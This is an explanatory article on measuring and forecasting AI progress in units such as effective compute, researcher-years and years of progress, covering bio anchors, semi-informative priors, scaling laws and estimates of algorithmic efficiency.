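# Measuring AI progress in units other than calendar years

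## What does it mean to measure AI progress in units other than years?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually give dates, such as the year by which machines will do most office work or match the best scientists. Many forecasters now also measure progress in other units, such as the computing power used to train a model, a model's score on a set of tests, or the amount of progress made in a typical past year. They do this because the amount of progress in a calendar year varies with the speed of the field, which AI systems that help with AI research can change.

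### What a dated forecast contains

People in the field call this kind of forecast an AI timeline. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, defines it as the time left before AI has truly transformative effects on the world. The milestones have several names, including artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything a person can do) and superintelligence, and their boundaries are blurry. The essay compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly plan for the cloud from the valley, but as they climb they will struggle to say exactly when they entered it.

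The forecast dates span a wide range. The essay cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines. His distribution at the time peaked in 2028 and had its median in 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

A predicted date for an AI milestone combines a claim about how much progress the milestone needs with a claim about how fast that progress will happen. Two people can agree on how much progress is needed but name years far apart, or they can name the same year for incompatible reasons. You can't tell from the dates alone where they disagree.

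*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) separates how far AI has to progress from how fast it progresses. The report concerns the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Its central approximation is that this time equals distance divided by average speed. Davidson measured distance in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. The best guess was four, meaning the more capable system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the weaker one, but anything from one to eight seemed plausible. A simple model of rising human investment gave an average speed of half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four would take eight years.

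A fuller simulation kept the gap at four orders of magnitude but changed how quickly it was crossed. Modeling human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully raised the estimate from eight years to about twelve. Letting AI automate part of the research along the way lowered it to about five.

Other forecasts also combine a distance with a speed. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, uses a compute requirement as the distance and calculates the speed from growth in investment, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. It gives a probability for each year. The distance can also be measured in revenue. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes a forecasting model by the team behind the "AI 2027" scenario, includes a deliberately crude revenue extrapolation. The leading AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion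 a year and growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would grow 5,000-fold to $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, by around the end of 2031.

### A change of variable

Mathematicians would call the move from years to another unit a change of variable. Let E stand for some quantity that drives capability, and t for calendar time. Then capability depends on E, and E depends on t:

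capability = f(E), where E = g(t)

A graph of capability against years combines the two relationships. Its slope at any moment is the capability gained per unit of E multiplied by the units of E gained per year. While E grows at a steady rate, each year corresponds to the same step in E, so switching the axis from years to E only relabels the tick marks. When the growth of E speeds up or slows down, the graph against years bends, even though the relationship between E and capability has not changed.

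Suppose E grows tenfold, or one order of magnitude, each year, and a milestone needs a thousand times today's E, or three orders of magnitude. At that pace, the milestone arrives in three years. If the pace doubles after the first year, to two orders of magnitude a year, the remaining two orders of magnitude take one more year, and the milestone arrives after two years in total. If the pace halves after the first year instead, the remaining two take four more years, for a total of five. The forecast in units of E is right in all three cases, but the three-year forecast is right only if the pace stays constant. It is off by one year if growth speeds up and by two years if growth slows down.

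Calendar time worked well as a measure of AI progress for so long because the inputs happened to grow steadily. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) charts OpenAI's total research and development compute from 2018 to 2025 alongside the time horizon of its AI agents, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Both are close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so years and compute predict the past equally well, and data like these cannot show which is the better axis. Their forecasts differ only if the steady growth changes. In the paper's model, compute growth causes proportional growth in the time horizon, so a slowdown in compute would slow the time horizon too, while a forecast based on calendar years would continue the old trend.

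### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by feeding it text, measuring how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations in the whole run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute a developer can buy is the budget multiplied by the number of operations per dollar, so its growth rate, in orders of magnitude per year, is the sum of the growth rates of those two factors.

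Scaling laws are the empirical regularities that make training compute interesting to forecasters. They relate a model's prediction error, or loss, to the size of the model and the amount of training data. With the symbols slightly simplified, the version in *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. L₀ is a floor that no amount of scale removes, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The two fractions shrink as N and D grow, with a regular kind of diminishing return. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in N would halve the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size. The first halving might take a billion extra parameters and a later one a trillion. This is why forecasters count in orders of magnitude: equal multiplications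 of the input bring equal proportional cuts in that part of the loss.

The paper accounts for better methods by treating N and D as if they grew exponentially each year, even when the actual model and dataset stay the same size. This is a reasonable way to summarise the past, but it puts the calendar year in the formula and so assumes a steady pace that AI-assisted research would disturb.

### Automating AI research

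AI researchers think of a change to a model or its training, write the code to try it, run the experiment on the chips they have, and use the result to decide what to try next. Automating AI research means having AI systems do these steps. The *AI Futures* model separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments. Its "automated coder" could replace a project's entire coding staff, while its "superhuman AI researcher" also matches the best human researcher in taste and makes all the human researchers obsolete. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a more practical test of full automation, which is whether a company could take all but five or ten people off the research and, after a short adjustment, have its progress slow by less than 5%.

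Research automation matters long before it is complete, because it creates a feedback loop in which capability depends on E and the growth of E depends on capability. A trend fitted to calendar years does not account for this loop. *AI Futures* points out that the simple extrapolation published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had time horizons growing exponentially in calendar time. The extrapolation therefore left out both research automation, which could speed up growth, and limits on chips, money and energy, which could slow it down.

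The question became practical in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the assessment estimated that capabilities at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because of this acceleration.

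### Families of unit

Some units measure the inputs to AI development. The main one is training compute, along with its adjusted form, effective compute. Another is the researcher-year, the work one researcher does in a year, so 100 people working for three years supply 300 researcher-years. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* uses a related unit. It estimates how long it would take to get from each milestone to the next if only humans worked on the software, then applies a multiplier for AI assistance to convert that estimate to calendar time.

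Capability scores measure the output of AI development. They include time horizons and capability indexes. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines a model's results on many tests into a single number.

Units in the remaining family are still called years, but they measure progress instead of time. A year of progress is the amount of progress the field made in one calendar year of a stated reference period. The pace of progress is the number of these years the field completes per calendar year. In the example above, a year of progress is a tenfold rise in E, and after the doubling the field makes two years of progress every twelve months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* states its conclusions in this unit. It gives about a 60% chance that AI systems improving their own software would make more than three years of progress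 in less than one calendar year, and about a 20% chance that they would make more than ten.

Years of progress appeal mostly because they are easy to grasp, but the unit means little until the forecaster names the reference period. Redwood Research's essay equates one year of overall progress with about a 15-fold increase in effective compute, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Its median guess for the first year after full automation is six orders of magnitude, which equals five years of progress. At the rate in Davidson's simple model, half an order of magnitude a year, the same increase would equal twelve years. The forecaster also has to specify which kind of progress is being counted. Forethought's three years measure total progress, from more computing power and better software together, though in its scenario software alone has to produce all of it. Three years of software progress would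 be a smaller amount.

### What a good unit needs

A useful unit has to be measurable. Training compute is fairly measurable because it depends on physical facts, such as chips and running times, though outsiders often have to reconstruct them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* converted dollars spent into operations performed, using guesses about which chips OpenAI used, their prices, and how fully it used them. Capability scores are easier to check from outside, but measuring them can become impractical. In *AI Futures*, Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR would have almost given up on measuring time horizons, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and to time with human workers.

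Equal steps on the scale should also represent equal amounts of what it measures. Otherwise, it is unclear what it means for progress to accelerate. A thermometer meets this requirement because ten degrees is the same rise in temperature anywhere on its scale. Exam marks generally don't, since going from 40 to 50 may take less learning than going from 90 to 95. Compute meets it as a count of operations, but whether each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability is a separate and harder question.

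Finally, the unit has to predict something people care about, and the units that are easiest to count tend to do this worst. Davidson acknowledges that the compute framework can estimate when AI could readily automate 30% of research and development, but not when an AI system will become aware of its own situation or superhuman at persuasion. Those developments may matter more for safety.

No unit in use does well on all these counts, and the choice of unit can determine whether progress appears to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a change of pace in four measures of capability. Three showed a change around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, an index built on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, fitted a single straight line. The benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside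 tools, which Epoch AI suggests may reward skills that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break with much confidence. Until someone resolves the disagreement, a "year of progress" from before the break will equal a different fraction of a recent year's progress depending on which of the four measures is used.

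## How does a forecast change when the unit changes?

The choice of unit matters even for a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone will build AGI by 2036. The answer depends on how much work researchers do before then if their work drives progress, or on how much computing power is used if that drives it.

### Counting attempts

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated the probability that someone who knows almost nothing about how AI works should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year the Dartmouth conference founded the field, and who learns once a year how much effort is going into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI. The report uses a strict definition of AGI: programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any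 human, at no greater cost.

The method treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each failure is evidence that the chance is low. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for such cases, gives the first trial a 50% chance. With one trial per calendar year, it puts the probability of AGI by 2036 at 20%. It also implies that the Dartmouth researchers should have expected a 91% chance of success within ten years, which is absurd. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much smaller "first-trial probability", based on how often ambitious research efforts have succeeded. His central value was 1/300, and he considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable.

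The calculation for calendar years is short. The chance of success in the first year is 1/300, and each failed year adds one to the denominator. The years from 1956 to 2020 supply 64 failures, so the chance for the next year is 1/364, then 1/365 if that year fails too, and so on. The probability of 16 more failures in a row is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because all the numbers in between cancel. The probability of at least one success is the remainder, 16/379, or about 4%.

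The forecaster chooses how fast failures lower the estimate. Davidson called this parameter the number of virtual successes and usually set it to one. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an estimate that starts at 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 failures with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

A trial doesn't have to be a year. Davidson also tried a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone had used to develop an AI system. He chose percentages over fixed amounts because he was unsure of the requirement by several orders of magnitude, and because each successive 1% plausibly brings a similar amount of progress. These are Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036:

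| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

In the central column, the probability doubles when researcher-years replace calendar years, and nearly quadruples when compute does.

If a field grows at a constant exponential rate, every year contains the same number of 1% increases, so counting effort and counting years are equivalent. Davidson used this to set the first-trial probability for researcher-years. He took 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014, as typical, and chose the probability so that a field growing at that rate would get exactly the same forecast in either unit. But AI was growing faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by about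 11% a year for two decades, which means about 2.6 times as many trials per year as in the typical field.

A rough formula reproduces the result. If trials come k times as fast as in the typical field, the 64 failures become 64k and the 16 further trials become 16k. The probability is then approximately

16k / (299 + 80k)

With k = 1, the probability is 16/379, as before. With k = 2.6, it is about 8%, close to the 7.9% that Davidson reports. The probability doesn't rise by the full factor of 2.6 because a faster-growing field has also had more failures, which lower the estimate. If AI research had grown by only 3% a year, the probability would have fallen to 3.2%.

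The compute row also depends on a forecast of the size of future training runs. Davidson assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and that the most expensive run by then would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. The largest run in 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. With central values for everything else, the lower budget gave a 7% chance of AGI and the higher one 13%, or roughly 10% on average. The rest of the rise to 15% is mostly because Davidson put half the weight on the idea that failures only began to count once developers could afford computing on the scale of a human brain, which leaves far fewer failures to learn from. The change of unit alone therefore explains a little over half of the jump from 4% to 15%.

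Davidson gave the three kinds of trial equal weight and arrived at 8%. The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than the unit does, since varying it across its plausible range changes the calendar-year figure from 1% to 9%. One weakness Davidson lists is that the method does not use evidence about how capable AI systems already are.

### Converting a compute requirement into dates

A forecaster who wants to use evidence about AI systems can estimate how much compute AGI would take and then work out when somebody could afford it. The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which people in the field call biological anchors, or bio anchors. Cotra warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". It forecasts when there could be a "transformative model", one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

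The human brain is the one known example of a general intelligence, so Cotra looked for ways to say how much computation went into making it. There were several answers, and she spread her belief across them. All are stated in terms of 2020 algorithms, which makes 2020 the reference date for effective compute. Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of the report, gives these typical values and weights:

| Basis for the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
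|---|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
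| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

"Horizon" here means how much experience a model needs before one can tell whether a change improved it, ranging from about a second to decades. It differs from the time horizon that METR measures. The medium-horizon estimate was eleven orders of magnitude higher than the roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the largest model of the day.

Cotra converted the requirement into dates using three growth rates. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the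 original estimate for 2036 at roughly 15%. That equals Davidson's central figure for compute trials, but the match is weak evidence for either estimate because Davidson had taken price and spending projections from a draft of Cotra's report.

By 2026 a median in the 2050s looked far too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces most of the error to the conversion. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumed growth rates with data from Epoch AI. The projections for spending and the price of computing had held up well, but the projection for algorithmic progress had not. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but the observed figure was about 200%, or a tripling each year. Effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year, against 3.6-fold in the forecast. Algorithms account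 for a factor of about 2.3 in that threefold shortfall, and smaller errors, such as ignoring that training runs would get longer, account for the rest.

Errors in a growth rate compound. After ten years, 30% annual improvement makes algorithms about 14 times as efficient, while 200% makes them about 59,000 times as efficient. Alexander describes the whole distance in the forecast as about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that takes about 22 years to cross. At 10.7-fold growth it takes about 12. (Cotra's own dates were later than this simple division suggests, partly because she expected growth to slow.)

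The 30% figure rested mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of only about 70% a year. Cotra then chose a slower rate because she thought researchers can optimise directly for a fixed benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model treated such rates as single fixed values, which made its conclusions overconfident. In hindsight, this seems right, because the model allowed almost no range for the rate that caused most of the error, even though its compute requirement spanned thirteen orders of magnitude.

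### Was the requirement itself sound?

Other critics rejected the requirement itself, regardless of the growth rates. Yudkowsky opens *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) with an imagined argument against Hans Moravec, a roboticist who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant long before the 2050s. Karnofsky defended the method on more modest grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that scaling up 2020 methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit. An earlier arrival by some cleverer route would not contradict that limit.

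The argument resumed in December 2025, when Yudkowsky complained in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that poorly supported estimates such as the 30-year median had governed the foundation's funding. In a long reply under the post, a commenter defended bio anchors as flawed but better than every other method of forecasting timelines. The commenter conceded that the central comparison, between brains and computers, has little support. It assumes that human designs lag behind nature's by a similar factor in many different fields, and the evidence for this was an eight-page document covering a few cases.

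The same reply attributed the late date mainly to the missing feedback loop from AI-assisted research. Davidson's 2023 model added that loop and kept Cotra's way of setting the requirement, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's corrected growth rates then moved it to 2030. The two corrections are similar in size, but only the growth rates can explain why AI was ahead of schedule by 2025, because AI had hardly begun to speed up research by then.

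Alexander thinks the dispute over the anchors turned out not to matter much. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the one that assumes a brain-sized network learning from hours or days of experience would barely change the forecast. This shows that the forecast doesn't depend on the strangest anchors, but not that the remaining one is correct. Alexander points out that the corrected date of 2030 matched informed opinion in early 2026, but informed opinion could be wrong too. The growth rates could be tested within five years, but the requirement is much harder to test before someone builds the system it describes.

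### Letting compute drive the algorithms

Cotra's conversion left one part of the forecast tied to the calendar. Algorithms improved at a set rate per year, whatever anyone spent on research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* removes that tie with a model of two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of current algorithms. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C. In the second equation, E is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, and dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve. The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help. A larger β means each further improvement is harder to find.

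Dividing the second equation by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which happens when algorithms grow at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. The paper estimates that the system reaches this state within months. It also assumes that training compute and experiment compute are constant shares of a company's total, so a slowdown in the total slows growth in the time horizon through both smaller training runs and slower algorithmic progress. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon also halves.

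The model assumes that computing power limits research and labour doesn't. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, who built it, say this rules out a runaway loop in which AI systems doing research improve software without more chips. They also tried a version that included human researchers, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff was growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This result supports leaving labour out of the model only while research labour means human staff. Once AI systems do much of the research, the supply of labour can grow many times faster than 1.6-fold a year, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker don't claim the model is accurate once a software loop takes hold.

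As a test, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family share nearly the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. With methods unchanged, ten times more compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The trend flattened somewhat at the highest compute levels, and they do not call the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

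The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. If the growth rate halved in 2028, for example, a milestone due in 2029 would slip by one year, and one due in 2034 would slip by six. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays are longer still, and AI that completes week-long tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

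### When a forecast survives a change in investment

Take the observed growth rates from the bio anchors retrospective. Compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together add about 1.03 orders of magnitude of effective compute annually. Suppose a milestone lies four orders of magnitude away, and that investors lose their nerve and compute growth halves tomorrow. The new arrival time depends on which parts of the forecast the forecaster had tied to the calendar:

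| Tied to the calendar | Orders of magnitude per year after the cut | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.03 | 3.9 |
| Algorithmic progress only, as in bio anchors | 0.76 | 5.3 |
| Nothing, as in the compute-slowdown model | 0.52 | 7.7 |

The requirement is the same in every row, and only the date has to be recalculated. But stating the requirement in effective compute, as the second row does, is not enough to calculate the date, because half of effective compute is algorithms, and the forecaster still has to decide whether those improve with time, with experiments or with people.

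A forecast in units of compute still holds after a change in investment if the change affects only how fast compute grows, not what a given amount of compute can do. An across-the-board cut fits this description fairly well, but a change in how companies use their chips may not. Under Davidson's definition, for example, a compute trial happens only when someone trains a system with more compute than anyone has used before. If the largest training run had stayed at its 2020 size until 2036, there would have been no trials. The compute version would then have given a zero probability of AGI, however much companies spent on experiments or on running existing models, while the calendar version would still have given 4%.

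New methods can also break the link. Reasoning models, whose arrival around 2024 coincided with faster growth in time horizons, use more computation on each answer. That computation comes after training, so a forecast indexed to training compute would have missed the change even with a perfect projection of investment.

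## What is effective compute, and how is it estimated?

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed the earlier GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to heavy post-training of a smaller model; post-training is the stage that follows a model's basic training in predicting text. Ranking the two models by training compute alone would put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Effective compute accounts for better methods by counting them as if they were extra compute.

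### The formula and the question inside it

Effective compute, E, is a product:

E = A × C

As in the compute-slowdown model, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of current algorithms, with A equal to 1 at a fixed reference date.

To find A, one has to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and the methods of 2024 would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well. With 2024 as the reference date, A is 10 and the model's effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP. Economists do something similar when they state old wages in today's prices. If the new methods help equally at every scale, changing the reference date multiplies every model's effective compute by the same factor, so the ratio between any two models stays the same.

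Almost nobody measures effective compute directly, because a company has no reason to spend ten times as much training a model with outdated methods just to match one it already has. Researchers instead estimate it from extrapolations, small experiments or comparisons between existing models.

A covers more than algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026), a survey of the evidence, uses the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better training data. Cheaper chips count toward C instead, because they let a developer buy more operations.

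C also includes gains from using the same chips more efficiently, but these are easily counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical post whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, gives an example. A company runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company might count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but C already includes the recovered operations.

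### Matching two generations at the same score

A company that keeps good records can estimate A directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. The company trains one model in 2025 on 10²⁵ FLOP and another in 2026, with newer methods, on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute they would need to match the 2026 model's measured performance, say 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a gain of about 3.3-fold in one year. Davidson guesses that the rumours of tenfold annual gains at AI companies come from this kind of calculation.

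Outsiders rarely see a company's scaling curves, so they look for published models that reach the same score at different dates. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The drop works out to about 1.7-fold a year, the figure Cotra started from.

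Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for language models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI uses the trend in MMLU scores with compute among older GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result implies that training became two to five times more compute-efficient each year.

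Estimates based on only a few models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that gain represented a typical month of progress, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Developers differ in training efficiency at any given moment, which makes annual progress harder to estimate. In September 2026, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* announced that the company had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer operations. A trend line drawn through one model from each developer would mix the difference between their training recipes with progress over time.

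### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

With hundreds of models, researchers can fit a formula to all of them at once. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied computer vision in 2022, defining progress as a fall in the training compute that a given performance requires. Ho, Besiroglu and others then turned to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Their scaling law treats the number of parameters, N, and the amount of data, D, as if they grew each year. In simplified symbols:

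effective parameters = N × e^(gt)

effective data = D × e^(ht)

Here t is the number of years since the reference date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods stretch each parameter and each piece of data. The researchers choose g, h and the constants of the scaling law so that the formula predicts the models' losses as closely as possible. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute is roughly 6 × effective parameters × effective data, and dividing one by the other gives

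A = e^((g+h)t)

If better methods made each parameter 1.5 times as effective and each piece of data twice as effective every year, A would triple annually.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, the source of the widely quoted "threefold", with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Epoch AI reports a later calculation on updated data that kept the central estimate but widened the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

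The method has trouble separating the effects of better algorithms and bigger training runs because algorithms improved while training runs grew. It also assumes that every developer has the same A on the same date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, one of the researchers behind the compute-slowdown model, argued that this assumption could bias the result far in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's Ho, the paper's first author, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The threefold figure has been a useful but imprecise convention.

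### Removing innovations one at a time

Experiments avoid these problems because the researcher controls what changes. They measure an innovation's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the innovation's benefit. Gundlach and colleagues define this gain as a function f(C) because some gains change with scale. Training with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old method on C FLOP. If the old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one needs 5 × 10¹⁷, the gain at that scale is 2.

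They started from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and varied one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes word order. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes improved compute efficiency by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, but when they tested the changes together, the gain was only 7.9 times.

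Innovations evidently overlap, so their separate gains can't simply be multiplied, though companies often describe progress as a list of such gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that every leading developer regularly finds "compute multipliers", many around 1.2, some around 2 and a few around 10. Amodei put overall progress at about 1.68-fold a year in 2020 and guessed that it had reached about fourfold a year by 2025.

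Patel and Han (2026) extended the experiments to training data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models using different combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because loss isn't comparable across different training data, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the period, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them is reasonable here and gives a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

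That is much slower than most estimates for language models, and the small scale is one likely reason. GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. But small scale could bias the estimate in either direction. Patel and Han think careful data filtering may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also think model research mainly contributed by making huge training runs workable, which no experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can detect. They tested only public recipes and left out post-training.

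The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives a similar rate. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training the original in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small open project, matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to running the hardware better, 5 to learning algorithms and 8 to data. Only the last two belong in A, and their combined factor of 40 over seven years works out to 1.7-fold a year.

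The same post argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three model families on HellaSwag, including Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT from 2023. The models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The reply finds a gain of more than tenfold without synthetic data or help from a stronger model. This casts doubt on the post's estimate but doesn't refute it, because the families may also differ in the quality of their ordinary data.

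### Working back from capability scores

Developers stopped publishing many of the details that a scaling law needs, but their models still take public tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed that

score = k × ln(C) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods.

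To find k, they needed models of different sizes with the same recipe, and they had enough data for three families from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, each model's score and training compute give its b. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To raise the score by that much with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply training compute by

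e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

so the central estimate is a sixfold gain a year. The range across the three families runs from no gain at all to 50-fold, mostly because they disagree about k:

| Family used to find k | k | Annual gain among the most capable models | Annual gain among the most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) | 8× (6–10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) | 4× (3–6×) |
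| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) | 30× (20–40×) |

The last column follows the models with the highest b at each date instead of those with the highest scores, and gives a central estimate of ninefold. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out.

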